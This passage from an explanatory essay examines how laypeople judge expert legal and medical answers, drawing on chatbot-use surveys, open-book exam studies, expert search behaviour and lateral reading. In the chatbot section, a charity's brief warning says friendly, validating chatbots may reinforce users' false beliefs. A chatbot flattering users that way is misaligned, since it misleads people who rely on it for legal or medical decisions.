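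One of their examples shows what a check might have found. A neighbour has failed to get planning permission to replace a house, and a builder has arrived with a digger, apparently to knock the house down and pass it off as an accident. The lawyer's advice begins with the general rule that development, including demolition, needs planning permission, and cites section 57 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990. The model's advice cites section 196 of the same Act as a ban on demolition in conservation areas without consent.

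The model's citation has two problems. The first is that it cites section 196, which covers certain planning appeals, but the offence of demolishing a building in a conservation area without permission is in section 196D. A layperson could discover this in a few minutes by opening the Act on the UK government's legislation website. The second problem, which is harder to spot, is that nobody has said the house is in a conservation area, so the rule may not apply. To notice this, the reader has to check whether the facts meet the rule's conditions, not only whether the law exists.

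Warnings about relying on chatbots for legal advice may not make people much more careful. *Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a Princeton thesis, describes an experiment in which over 900 people read a legal scenario and asked a chatbot for advice. Some first saw a weak, medium or strong warning, and others saw a marketing claim about GPT-4's performance on the bar exam. Neither the warnings nor the claim significantly affected trust. The strongest warnings may have had a modest effect, but the evidence was inconclusive.

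### What people ask chatbots about the law

Many people already take their legal problems to a chatbot. The legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people in the UK between December 2025 and January 2026. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64.

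JUSTICE recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. The sample matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity, but people who do online surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than average, so the true figure may be lower. In the Princeton thesis, 21% of participants had used a chatbot for legal advice. Most of them found the advice credible and acted on it.

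Only 6% of the chatbot users in JUSTICE's survey relied on a chatbot alone. Chatbot users consulted 3.7 sources on average, compared with 1.9 for everyone else with a dispute. They may have been checking the chatbot's answers, or they may have had more difficult problems or liked doing research. They were less likely than other people to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%) and somewhat more likely to have contacted an advice service such as Citizens Advice. Some may have used a chatbot because they couldn't afford a solicitor, and others may have decided that they no longer needed one.

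Many of the 77 people who shared their conversations had asked direct questions about their rights in disputes over faulty goods, dismissal or housing. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) quotes a tenant who asked the chatbot what to do about a landlord claiming the whole deposit. A useful answer would depend on where the tenant lived, the terms of the tenancy agreement, whether the landlord had protected the deposit in an approved scheme and what evidence there was of damage. The tenant may not have known to mention any of these, so the usefulness of the answer depends largely on whether the chatbot asks about them.

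Others wanted help with tasks that depended less on a chatbot's legal knowledge, such as improving a complaint letter or explaining an email from their own solicitor in "normal person language". One person, contacted by a bailiff about council tax on a home they had left months earlier, asked for a script to use on the phone. These requests suggest that a chatbot can help people act on their rights once they know them, which Denvir's students did badly. But a well-written letter can still rest on the wrong rule, and the sender may be less likely to notice if it sounds professional.

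Some people used chatbots to check their lawyers' work. One was unimpressed that a solicitor handling a property purchase had used Google Maps to verify the height of a building, and wanted to know whether this was acceptable. To judge the chatbot's answer, a layperson would have needed to know what solicitors normally do.

People also asked for reassurance. Some were frightened of going to court, and one person asked whether the chatbot agreed with their view of a possible medical negligence claim. JUSTICE warns that chatbots designed to be friendly and validating may be more likely to make mistakes and reinforce false beliefs. Asking for agreement also invites confirmation bias, which Recchia and colleagues saw even in people with no personal stake in the answer.

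JUSTICE has so far studied what people asked the chatbots and not the quality of the replies, so its findings don't show how often the chatbots were right. People also chose which conversations to share and may have held back the most private or embarrassing ones. JUSTICE plans follow-up interviews, which could begin to show whether people acted on the advice and what happened to their disputes.

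## What references add in open-book examinations

When laypeople do badly at researching a medical or legal problem, it is hard to tell how much is due to the sources they found and how much to their lack of training. Open-book examinations help separate the two, because everyone taking them has studied the subject and only access to references varies.

### A trial with 825 doctors

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certifies US doctors in general adult medicine, who take further examinations to stay certified. Many complained that a closed-book test didn't reflect their work, since they look things up when treating patients. In 2016 ABIM tried an open-book alternative. Lipner, Brossman and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics*, randomly assigned 825 doctors to take the same 120-question examination with or without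 UpToDate, an online medical reference, and with either the usual time or 15 extra minutes.

Doctors with UpToDate averaged 110 seconds per question, 39% more than the 79 seconds for doctors without it. They opened it for 45% of the questions, according to I.M. Matters' *'Open-book' format does not appear to affect MOC test performance* (2017). If they answered the other questions as fast as the group without UpToDate, opening it added an average of about 69 seconds per question (31 / 0.45).

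ABIM (2017) described the effect on results in terms of the pass rate, which it expected to change very little. UpToDate may still have helped many doctors, because those who would have passed anyway can improve their scores a lot without affecting the pass rate. Kuehn (2017), reporting on the trial for the news site Medscape, notes that stronger doctors seemed to gain more than weaker ones.

The examination separated strong candidates from weak ones slightly better when they had the reference. Average discrimination, which measures how well a question separates the two groups, rose from 0.34 to 0.39. Lipner and colleagues also found that a single underlying ability explained most of the pattern of answers in both formats, and concluded that the examination tested the same thing with the reference as without it. But that ability could include some skill at searching, if the doctors who know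 most also search best.

The examination didn't count towards certification, so participants may have tried less hard than usual. The trial also tested only one reference. ABIM had an interest in the result because it employed three of the four authors and was considering buying access to UpToDate for its real examinations. It introduced UpToDate in some of those examinations in 2018.

### Why open-book scores are not always higher

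An earlier review, *Comparing Open-Book and Closed-Book Examinations* (Durning, Dong and colleagues, 2016), found no general advantage for people with references. It examined 37 studies, mostly of college students at a single institution. Scores were typically similar in the two formats or higher in closed-book examinations. In the three studies that measured time, students took 10% to 60% longer when they could use references.

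A book can hardly make someone worse at answering a question, so the higher closed-book scores need another explanation. Preparation may be part of the explanation. Findings on study time were inconsistent, but where studies found a difference, students usually prepared more for closed-book examinations, and closed-book scores were higher particularly when they had done so. Students also had little practice using books in examinations, and some examiners may have set harder open-book questions because students could look up simple facts. Lipner and colleagues avoided this last problem by giving both groups the same questions.

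References made a clearer difference in a recertification examination for a medical subspecialty. *Effects and Unforeseen Consequences of Accessing References* (2018) compared the results of 546 doctors who took it between 2013 and 2016. Those with references averaged 534 points, compared with 473 for those without, after adjustment for how well each doctor had done when first certified. This was a real examination, so motivation was less of a concern than in ABIM's trial, but the adjustment may not have removed every difference between the groups. Doctors with references were also about 13 times as likely to finish a section with less than a minute left.

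### Which questions become easier

Imperial College London moved its medical examinations online during the COVID-19 pandemic and let students use the whole internet. *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* (Davies, McLean and colleagues, 2021) compared 337 second-year students who took the 2020 examination with 320 who had taken a closed-book version the year before. The average score rose from 72% to 86%, even though students had only about a minute per question.

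Davies and colleagues sorted the questions into those that required only recall and those that required students to understand or apply an idea. They expected the internet to help mainly with recall:

| Type of question | Closed book, 2019 | Open internet, 2020 | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 73.0% | 88.7% | 15.7 points | 58% |
| Understanding or application | 70.4% | 84.4% | 14.0 points | 47% |

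Recall questions benefited more, but the two gains were closer than the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that students often miss a question about applying an idea because they have forgotten a fact it depends on, and can do the rest themselves once they find it. Only four questions in 2019 and six in 2020 tested application, so the second row mostly describes questions on understanding.

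The comparison has some weaknesses. The two years had different students, and their papers shared only 16 questions. Nobody supervised the 2020 examination, so some students may have helped each other. The final-year course at the same medical school concentrates on clinical reasoning, and its students had the same median mark in their open-book examination as the previous year's students had without references.

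The American Board of Family Medicine has better data on individual questions because it has used the same ones both with and without references. Doctors can renew their certification with a one-day closed-book examination, which allows about 1.3 minutes per question. Since 2019 they have also been able to answer 25 questions online every three months, with up to five minutes for each and free use of books and the web. *Examining the Construct Stability of the Family Medicine Certification Scale* (O'Neill, Stelter and Wang, 2024) compared the difficulty of 298 questions in the two formats. Of these, 128 were easier online, 60 were harder and 110 showed no significant difference.

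Two doctors on the board's staff then reviewed the questions that had changed. Almost all of the easier ones could be looked up in two or three minutes by typing key words from the question into a search engine. Most of the harder ones described complicated cases that required more reading and several searches, which would be hard to finish in five minutes.

Some questions may appear harder with extra time and a search engine partly because the board measures each question's difficulty relative to the others. If most questions become easier and one stays the same, that one can register as harder even though doctors answer it correctly just as often.

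### Knowing what to look up

A reference works best for someone who already knows which detail is missing. Suppose a doctor wants to prescribe an antibiotic that the kidneys remove from the body, and the patient has kidney disease. The doctor knows the dose must be lower but has forgotten by how much, and can find the number in a minute. A layperson with the same reference may find the standard dose and stop there, without realising that the patient's kidneys matter. Durning and colleagues similarly argue that doctors need knowledge both to guide a search and to fit what they find into what they already know.

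If this is right, people who know more should get more out of searching. In *Can Emergency Medicine Residents Reliably Use the Internet to Answer Clinical Questions?*, Krause, Moscati and colleagues tested this in 2007 and 2008 with doctors training in emergency medicine in Buffalo, New York. The doctors first answered 71 open-ended questions from memory and were told to write "unsure" unless they would act on the answer with a patient. They got 32% right and 28% wrong, and were unsure about 40%. A week later, 33 of them used Google to retry the questions they had missed. This time they got 59% right and 33% wrong, and were unsure about 8%.

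The doctors who had known more at the start also did better with Google. Each doctor retried only the questions they had missed, so the best doctors were probably left with harder questions on average, but they still found more of the answers.

Wrong answers fell from 28% to about 22% of all questions when the doctors in Krause and colleagues' study could search the internet. Krause and colleagues were alarmed by what they saw as a rise from 28% to 33%, and concluded that the internet had given the doctors a false sense of security. But the 33% counts only the questions the doctors retried, which were about 68% of the original set. Right answers rose from 32% to as much as 72% of all questions, assuming that searching would not have spoiled any answers that were right the first time. The worry about confidence is still reasonable, because the doctors knew they had missed every one of the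 retried questions before, yet they were prepared to treat a patient on the basis of a wrong answer to a third of them.

Results for fully qualified family doctors show a similar pattern. Almanac's *Changes in Family Medicine Certification Examination Performance in Longitudinal Assessment* (2025) summarises a study by Virani, Fleischer and Peterson, who predicted how 12,851 doctors would score on the one-day examination. Those who chose the online format scored 39 points more than predicted, on a scale from 200 to 800. Doctors who did well beat their predictions by 100 points, while those predicted to fail scored lower than expected. The overall gain can't be attributed to references alone, because the online format also spreads the questions over several years and gives feedback, which Virani and colleagues think helped doctors remember what they learned.

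Strong candidates don't always gain most. When Imperial's second-year students were given internet access, the standard deviation of their scores fell from 11 to 8 percentage points, which suggests that weaker students were catching up. Students who would have scored 90% without the internet had little room to improve, and many of the answers were easy enough for weaker students to look up.

Sibbald, Pugh and colleagues (2023), in *Does allowing access to electronic differential diagnosis support threaten the reliability*, ran a randomised experiment with 50 first-year and 50 final-year medical students in Canada. The students answered 40 questions about diagnosis, half of them with Isabel, a program that suggests possible diagnoses for a set of symptoms. Average scores were 44% with Isabel and 36% without it. With Isabel, the questions separated strong from weak candidates better among final-year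 students but less well among first-years. Possibly the first-years couldn't judge the program's suggestions, so their scores depended more on luck.

### Writing questions that references don't answer

Examiners who allow references have to avoid testing only whether a candidate can use a search engine. Davies and colleagues recommend treating each question as a search task with three parts: working out what information is needed, finding it, and interpreting it. A question about which receptor a drug acts on is easy to search for, because the candidate knows exactly what to look for and already has the drug's name.

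Examiners can make a question harder to look up by leaving out the key term. For example, "What does the stomach fail to produce in pernicious anaemia?" takes a few seconds to look up. (The answer is intrinsic factor, a protein needed to absorb vitamin B12.) An examiner could instead ask what the stomach is most likely failing to produce in a woman with tingling feet, a haemoglobin level of 95 grams per litre and unusually large red blood cells. A candidate then has to recognise from the haemoglobin level that she is anaemic, connect this with the other findings and work out the likely cause before the same web page becomes useful.

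Davies and colleagues also advise examiners to search for the answer themselves, in case the results are misleading or make the question trivial. O'Neill and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, that someone with good computer skills but no medical training shouldn't be able to answer the question. GPQA's writers had a similar aim.

Chatbots weaken these defences because a candidate can paste in the whole case without working out what to search for. In *Curbside Consult with Dr. Jayne 6/26/23* (Dr. Jayne, 2023), a family doctor discusses an early test in which ChatGPT 3.5 answered 74% of more than 250 practice questions for the clinical informatics board examination. A colleague had asked why this mattered when candidates could already use any reference. The researchers answered that people using a reference still have to understand and combine what they find, whereas a chatbot can give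 a passing score to someone who knows nothing about the subject. Written examination questions suit a chatbot particularly well because the examiner has already chosen the relevant facts, which Bean and colleagues' participants had to do for themselves.

### Trained people and laypeople compared

These gains may not be comparable with those of laypeople. The figures for practising clinicians in the table come from a study by McKibbon and colleagues, which *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* summarises. The 23 clinicians took an average of 13 minutes per question, using whatever sources they liked, and went from 18 to 19 right answers out of 46.

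| People and task | Without references or search | With them | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-year medical students, basic science | 72% | 86% | 14 points |
| Medical students, diagnosis with Isabel | 36% | 44% | 8 points |
| Doctors training in emergency medicine | 32% | up to 72% | up to 40 points |
| Practising clinicians, clinical questions | 39% | 41% | 2 points |
| Laypeople, Levine and Mehrotra's vignettes | 50% | 54% | 4 points |
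| Laypeople, four minor ailments | 11% | 44% | 33 points |

The gains range from 2 to 40 points for trained people and from 4 to 33 for laypeople, so the table doesn't show that training makes search more useful. The questions differed too much to compare the two groups, since some asked for a single fact, such as a drug dose, and others for a judgment about a whole case. Most laypeople would probably have scored close to zero on the emergency doctors' questions.

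Starting scores also limit the possible gain, to 28 points for a group that begins at 72% and 89 points for one that begins at 11%. A medical student who knows most of the material may be missing only one fact on each question they get wrong without references, whereas a layperson may be missing several and not know what they are.

A fair comparison would give trained people and laypeople the same questions, with and without references. No published study appears to have tested laypeople on a full professional examination with web search. ABIM came close in a small pilot described by Lipner, Bovell and colleagues (2015), in which 23 doctors and non-medical staff answered three sets of 20 questions with outside resources. But the pilot was meant to test whether the format was practical, and its published summary gives no scores for either group.

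A baseline score already exists for such a test. Four non-physician employees of the American Board of Family Medicine, all with doctorates, took its 2009 certification examination without references. They scored between 24% and 35%, when guessing would have given 21.5% and passing required about 60%. Corrected for guessing, their 29% average is 0.10, close to the 0.12 that GPQA's non-experts scored with the web.

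Recchia and colleagues' web-only group came closest to taking a test with search. Half of the group's questions came from a bar exam preparation book, but participants had two options and about 20 minutes per question, whereas real bar exam candidates have four options and less than two minutes.

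## How experts and novices search differently

Exam scores show how much references help, but not what people do between reading a question and answering it. Search logs record part of that, including the words people typed and the pages they opened. White, Dumais and Teevan used a large collection of logs to compare experts with non-experts in medicine, finance, law and computer science (*Characterizing the Influence of Domain Expertise on Web Search Behavior*, 2009).

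Experts searching on their own topic were more successful than non-experts, according to the summary in *Lessons from the Journey* (2014), a later log study by Eickhoff, Teevan, White and Dumais. They saw results from a wider range of websites and spent less time on each page. They also went back more often to an earlier page, such as a list of results, to follow a link they hadn't tried. *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025) adds that the experts typed longer queries and were 50% more likely to use technical terms.

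### Who counts as an expert in a log

Search logs don't record people's qualifications, so White and colleagues inferred expertise from the sites people visited. *Exploiting Health Related Features to Infer User Expertise in the Medical Domain* (Palotti, Hanbury and Müller, 2014) explains that White's team counted people as medical experts if their searches led to PubMed, a database of medical research. For computer science, the team used the ACM Digital Library, which holds research papers.

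Palotti and colleagues consider PubMed use a weak indicator of medical expertise. About a third of the site's users are laypeople, and it matters more to medical researchers than to practising doctors. Classifying people by whether they use PubMed would also label a family doctor who never visits it a non-expert.

Mistakes of this kind make experts and non-experts look more alike than they are. If a third of the people counted as experts were really laypeople who searched like everyone else, the true experts would have to be 75% more likely than laypeople to use technical terms for the whole group to come out 50% more likely (2/3 × 75% = 50%). But the method also exaggerates the difference. Technical search terms are more likely to bring up PubMed, so some people may have counted as experts because of the words they typed.

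It is just as hard to tell from a log whether a search succeeded. Search companies often treat a click followed by a long stay on the page as a sign that the searcher is satisfied. But a person who finds a wrong answer, believes it and stops searching leaves the same record as a person who finds the right one. A long stay may also mean that the page is hard to understand, which is a particular problem when comparing novices with experts, who read faster.

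### Field knowledge and search skill

Experts in a field may also be better at using search engines, and it is hard to separate the effects of subject knowledge and search skill using logs. *Web search behavior of Internet experts and newbies* (Hölscher and Strube, 2000) reports an experiment that separated them, using searches about the introduction of the euro. Some participants were economics students and some weren't, and both groups included people with a lot of web experience and people with little. Hölscher's earlier German account, *Informationssuche im World Wide Web*, gives the main results.

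People with both kinds of knowledge solved an average of 3.2 of the five tasks. All the other groups solved about two, so neither kind of knowledge helped much without the other. People with only web experience focused on the form of their queries, for example by joining terms with "AND" and "OR". The economics students with little web experience mostly ignored such commands and were more inventive in their choice of words.

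Search engines of the late 1990s, such as AltaVista, required more technical skill than current ones do. Someone who knows economics but not search commands is probably at less of a disadvantage now that engines accept ordinary sentences. The change has helped people who know search commands but not economics less, because they still have to know what to ask.

An older experiment, *Efforts of search and subject expertise on information seeking* (1990), found more evidence that search skill helps. Computer scientists and professional online searchers looked for information about hypertext in a small computer database. Both groups did better than novices, and the professional searchers were slightly faster than the computer scientists. However, everything in the database was about the topic, so nobody had to work out which field a question belonged to or which pages to ignore.

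Chevalier and Dosso (2025), in *The Influence of Medical Expertise and Information Search Skills*, ran a harder test on the open web. They compared 10 medical students and residents with 10 computer science students, who knew almost no medicine but were more confident in their ability to search. Each person researched three medical tasks with no time limit, then closed the browser and wrote an answer from memory. Participants also rated their own answers from 1 (very bad) to 4 (very good).

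| Task | Medical group's score | Computer science group's score | Medical group's own rating | Computer science group's own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn about endometriosis | 3.9 out of 4 | 3.5 out of 4 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Choose a treatment | 85% | 10% | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Make a diagnosis | 90% | 0% | 3.2 | 2.9 |

(The 85% is odd, because ten people whose answers are either right or wrong can't average 85%. Perhaps somebody got half a mark.)

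The groups were very small, and the students' search skill was self-reported. The medical students had probably met similar cases before, so some may have needed the web very little. Still, they made nine correct diagnoses and the computer science students made none, which is a large difference. The computer science students didn't fail for lack of time, since they spent about 18 minutes on the diagnosis, compared with 12 for the medical group, though this difference in time was not statistically significant.

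### The steps of a search

Hölscher also watched 12 people who used the web professionally as they worked on 56 problems, and broke their searches down into 1,956 actions. The participants rarely went straight from a query to an answer, but reworded queries, returned to earlier results and switched between searching and following links. The process can still be divided into five steps: naming the problem, choosing terms, picking a result, reading it and deciding to stop. Chevalier and Dosso's diagnosis task shows what knowledge of the field adds at each step.

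The patient was a 47-year-old man with pain in the left hypochondrium, the part of the abdomen just under the left ribs. He had cutaneous lupus, an autoimmune disease of the skin, and polycythaemia, an excess of red blood cells. A scan showed two abnormally dark patches in his spleen. The answer was splenic infarction, in which part of the spleen dies because its blood supply is blocked.

**Naming the problem.** A doctor may see almost at once how the clues fit together. Polycythaemia makes blood more likely to clot, and a clot can block an artery in the spleen, killing tissue that then shows up dark on a scan. The doctor can then search for "splenic infarction" and check whether the description matches. The computer science students first had to work out that this was the condition to search for. On the endometriosis task, where the instructions named the condition, they did nearly as well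 as the medical group, though few of them mentioned treatments.

**Choosing terms.** Suppose the man had searched for his symptoms at home. Searching for "pain under left ribs" would probably lead to general health pages that list common causes, such as trapped wind and pulled muscles. Searching for "splenic infarction" would lead to medical reference pages that discuss blood disorders and what the scan should show. The general pages may be accurate, but they won't help him much unless they mention the spleen and he realises that his blood disorder matters.

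Some everyday expressions have a direct technical equivalent. Palotti and colleagues used a medical vocabulary that links "heart attack" to "myocardial infarction". "Pain under left ribs" has no direct equivalent because it fits many conditions. Technical words aren't enough to identify the condition either. The computer science students could copy "splenic hypodensities", the term for the dark patches, straight from the case, but these have several possible causes, including cysts, infections and tumours.

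Query length matters less than the choice of words. White and colleagues' experts typed longer queries than non-experts, but in Duggan and Payne's experiment with trivia questions about music and football, people who knew more about a topic typed shorter ones. A football fan may need only a player's name where somebody else has to describe the match. The people in White and colleagues' search logs were looking for whatever they needed, and the experts may have had more complicated questions.

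Palotti and colleagues got a similar result when they trained programs to tell whether someone was using a search engine for doctors or one for patients. Classifying everyone as a doctor would have been right 75.2% of the time. A program that used only the average length of each person's queries was right 76.0% of the time, and one that used medical vocabulary and grammar instead was right 87.2%. Some of that improvement may come from differences in which language people used, since many searched the patients' site in French or Spanish.

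Experts can also change their search terms when the first ones fail. *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* describes research by Monchaux and colleagues, who attribute successful searching mainly to frequently rewording queries with terms from the field.

In *The Impact of Technical Domain Expertise on Search Behavior and Task Outcome*, Kiseleva, Montes García and colleagues (2015) isolated the step of picking a result by giving everyone the same search results. The 29 participants, who all had some programming background, had to find pages that answered questions about Java and JavaScript, such as "Can you override a static method in Java?" Each question came with ten results in random order, and on average about five of them contained a good answer.

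Everyone favoured results near the top, even though the order meant nothing. People who had scored well on a Java test did this less and chose correct pages more often. Many of them probably knew the answer already, which makes the right page easy to recognise. A few people did badly on the test but still picked many correct pages. Kiseleva and colleagues suggest that these people could recognise an answer they couldn't have produced, as anyone checking a supplied answer hopes to do.

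Experts may also know which site they want before they search. When Chevalier and Dosso's medical students added words to their endometriosis queries, they mostly added the names of sites they already knew, such as those of a government health agency or an association of gynaecologists. The computer science students ended up on a patients' association site and unofficial health pages. Neither group used research databases much.

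People who know a field can read selectively. Duggan and Payne's better-informed participants spent less time on each page, as did White and colleagues' experts. The difference may also show in eye movements. Palotti and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which Cole and colleagues tried to infer how much people knew about genomics from their eye movements alone.

General web experience seems to help less at this step. *Differences between novice and experienced users in searching information on the World Wide Web* (Lazonder, Biemans and Wopereis) compared school students with similar knowledge of the subject but different amounts of web experience. The experienced students were better at finding the right website but not at finding the information within it.

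Duggan and Payne found that people who knew more about a topic gave up unpromising lines of enquiry sooner. In Hölscher's study, participants who lacked both field knowledge and web experience reworded their queries most often and tended to repeat themselves without making progress.

The opposite mistake is to stop too early with a wrong answer. All ten computer science students got the diagnosis wrong or gave up, yet they rated their answers at 2.9 on average, where 3 meant "good". They were much less satisfied with their answers on the treatment task, so they weren't overconfident about everything. On the diagnosis, they may have found a condition that explained some of the clues without knowing that the other clues counted against it.

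### Lateral reading

Search skill is more useful when the question is whether to trust a source. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with PhDs and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites. In one task, participants had up to five minutes to evaluate each of two articles on school bullying. One was on the site of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The other was from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples.

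The College's site has a professional-looking logo and describes its policies as based on the best available research. Students overwhelmingly judged it the more reliable of the two, and historians often thought both were reliable. Every fact-checker chose the Academy. Wineburg and McGrew also marked participants' descriptions of each site from 0 to 2:

| Group | American College of Pediatricians | American Academy of Pediatrics |
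|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Historians | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Students | 0.16 | 0.4 |

The fact-checkers did well because they read laterally, which means leaving a page to see what others say about its source. One spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for the organisation's name. He read its Wikipedia entry, which linked to critical reports from a newspaper and civil rights groups, and returned to the article a minute and 20 seconds later. Historians and students tended to stay on the site and look for signs of quality.

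According to Digital Promise, an education organisation, fact-checkers also took longer over search results and chose among them more carefully. Digital Promise says they reached their conclusions more slowly, but Wineburg and McGrew report that they were faster. Choosing carefully can save time overall, since a few extra seconds on the results can avoid several minutes on the wrong page.

Fact-checkers evaluate sources for a living, so in one sense the experts did better here too. But they didn't need to know anything about paediatrics. Who ran each organisation and what others thought of it settled the matter, and anyone could look that up. Reading the article on bullying more closely would not have revealed the College's history.

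Lateral reading is less helpful with a technical argument, because a respected source can be wrong and a reader can misapply what a good one says. Wineburg and McGrew mention earlier research in which historians asked who had written a document and what the author stood for, while mathematicians deliberately ignored who had written a paper. A proof's validity doesn't depend on its author, and the mathematicians could check the steps themselves. A lay judge who can't do that may reasonably rely on the author's reputation, but is then deferring to a well-chosen source.

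Chevalier and Dosso's treatment task shows how little a good source can help. An 83-year-old woman had had a stroke, had an irregular heartbeat that can cause another, and had fallen three times in two months. The question was whether to give her a drug that prevents clots but makes bleeding more dangerous. The correct answer was yes, because the benefit outweighed the risk.

The two groups' scores for site credibility did not differ significantly on this task, and both groups used the same Swiss medical journal. (The scores added up points for each page, so they partly reflect how many pages people opened.) Yet only one of the ten computer science students was marked correct. Ten coin tosses would give one or no correct answers only about 1% of the time. Some students may have given up or justified the right choice badly, but others probably chose wrongly because of the falls. They could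 read that falls increase the danger of bleeding without being able to judge whether three falls outweighed the risk of another stroke.

### Teaching people to read laterally

Lateral reading takes far less time to teach than medicine or law. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) added lessons on it to an online nutrition course at a large American state university. Afterwards, students read laterally more often and evaluated websites better. McGrew and Breakstone (2022), in *Civic Online Reasoning Across the Curriculum*, also found a significant improvement among 574 students who had lessons in several school subjects. Part of the gain between two tests can come from practice, so a trial with a comparison group is better evidence.

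*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) studied about 500 students taking a compulsory government course in the high schools of an American city. Half had the usual lessons, and the other half spent six lessons learning to check sources as fact-checkers do. The second group improved significantly more at judging the credibility of online content.

They learned that a web address ending in ".org" is no sign of quality, since anyone can buy one. Andrews (2022), in *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, gives the example of the International Life Sciences Institute, which describes itself on its .org site as a nonprofit working to improve health. A few seconds of searching shows that large food companies fund it. That funding is a good reason to be careful with its claims about nutrition, but a reader would still need to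 understand the research to know which claims are wrong.

Andrews reports that students who took six lessons, totaling five hours, doubled their scores but still earned only half of the possible points.

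## What people learn while they search

Five hours of lessons can make someone better at judging sources, but a lay judge also has to understand the subject. Some of that understanding might come from searching. A person who has never heard of an easement might know enough after an hour of reading to see that an answer about easements makes no sense. Researchers in a field called "search as learning" study this by comparing what people know before and after they use the web.

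Gadiraju, Yu and colleagues recruited 500 crowd workers, 50 for each of ten topics, for *Analyzing User Knowledge Gain in Informational Search Sessions on the Web* (2018). Each person took a test on their topic, searched the web for information about it and was tested again. After the researchers removed people who had entered no queries or given the same answer to every item, 420 remained.

In the tests, people marked each statement "true", "false" or "I don't know". To choose the statements, the researchers tried out about 30 per topic on 100 workers. They dropped statements as too easy if more than 80% of the workers got them right, and as too hard or ambiguous if fewer than 20% did.

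About 70% of the searchers scored higher after searching, and roughly 126 people did not. Gains were larger on less popular topics (correlation −0.87) and on topics where people had more often answered "I don't know" at the start (0.72). This is unsurprising, since people who already know most of the answers have little room to improve.

People who typed more complex queries learned more, as did those who spent more time actively reading pages. Their last queries were longer than their first and contained more distinct words, probably because they picked up vocabulary as they read. But these are only correlations, and diligent people may both read more and remember more.

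### What a quiz can miss

A gain on a test like this doesn't always mean that someone has learned something. A person might mark four of ten statements correctly before searching and answer "I don't know" to the other six. If they learn nothing from the search but become willing to guess, they will get about three of the six right by luck, and their score will rise from 40% to about 70%. Such guessing could explain part of the link between "I don't know" answers and larger gains.

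A test before the search also shows people what to look for. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) avoided quizzes for this reason in *Search or Chat?* and had people write down what they knew in their own words. They list four ways researchers have measured learning from search: quizzes, people's own reports, essays, and indirect signs such as the complexity of their queries. Each has weaknesses. For example, essays depend on how much effort people put into writing, and people can search for a technical term without understanding it.

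Quizzes also tend to understate the gap between laypeople and experts, particularly if the researchers remove the hardest questions. In an invented example, laypeople improve from 40% to 65% by searching, and experts score 95%, so search closes 25/55 of the gap, or 45%. Suppose the quiz also included an equal number of harder questions, on which laypeople improve from 10% to 15% and experts score 90%. Laypeople would then improve from 25% to 40% overall and experts would average 92.5%, so search would close only 15/67.5 of the gap, or 22%.

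The harder questions usually require reasoning, and people can learn many facts about a subject without being able to reason about it. Chevalier and Dosso's computer science students nearly matched the medical students after reading about endometriosis, but none of them could diagnose the man with the damaged spleen.

### Feeling knowledgeable after a search

Searching can also make people feel more knowledgeable than they are. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, had some participants use the internet to find explanations, for example of why golf balls have dimples. Participants then rated how well they could explain unrelated things, such as how tornadoes form. Those who had searched gave themselves higher ratings than those who had not.

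The researchers ran nine experiments, partly to rule out other explanations for this effect. People who searched the web might have rated themselves higher because they spent longer on the task or read better material, but the effect remained when both groups had the same content and the same time. This control also addresses the possibility that people without the web rated themselves lower because they had just struggled to explain something from memory.

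The searchers' high ratings would be reasonable if they assumed they could also use the internet to answer the later questions. To test this, the researchers asked people how active their brains would be while they answered. Searchers expected more activity, which suggests they thought the knowledge was in their own heads. In further experiments, the researchers found that the effect wasn't due to a general rise in confidence or a misunderstanding of the rating question, and that it appeared even when the search turned up nothing useful.

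*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the effect in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain things higher than people who read the same explanations without searching.

Fisher and colleagues never asked the searchers to give the explanations, so none of this shows that their ratings were too high. Pieschl did ask for explanations in 2021, using the same questions, and found that people were more overconfident about answers they wrote with the internet than about those they wrote without it. Mattes and Pieschl repeated that experiment in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* (2022) with 166 people, mostly students and trainees. Each person had 15 minutes to answer a question such as "Why are cloudy nights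 warmer?" and rated their confidence in the answer on a seven-point scale before and after writing it. Two raters then scored the answers.

Before writing, people overestimated their answers by 0.60 points with the internet and 0.25 without it. Afterwards, the figures were 0.55 and 0.25. Both differences are small, and they pass the usual threshold for statistical significance only because the researchers used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, instead of ordinary two-sided tests. The support is weaker than the study's summary suggests, though this isn't a failed replication.

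The experiment also tested a different claim from the original one. Mattes and Pieschl's participants judged answers they had written with the internet's help, whereas Fisher and colleagues' participants judged their own knowledge of things they hadn't looked up. A lay judge can overestimate either, and so put too much trust in a particular answer or in their own ability to manage without an expert.

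Mattes and Pieschl then showed people the scoring guide. An answer earned the lowest marks if it listed isolated facts, and the highest if it explained how all the important parts depended on one another and under what conditions. People who had seen the guide rated their internet-assisted answers accurately. Their answers were no better, so the guide had changed their idea of what a good answer required. Everyone saw the guide after answering two questions without it, so practice might have made their ratings more accurate, but a separate comparison of people with and without the guide gave similar results.

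This is encouraging for lay judges because the guide contained nothing about clouds or tornadoes. Anyone can check whether they can explain how the parts of an answer fit together, and someone who can only repeat a few facts has probably not understood it. This check is less useful for catching an explanation that is coherent but wrong.

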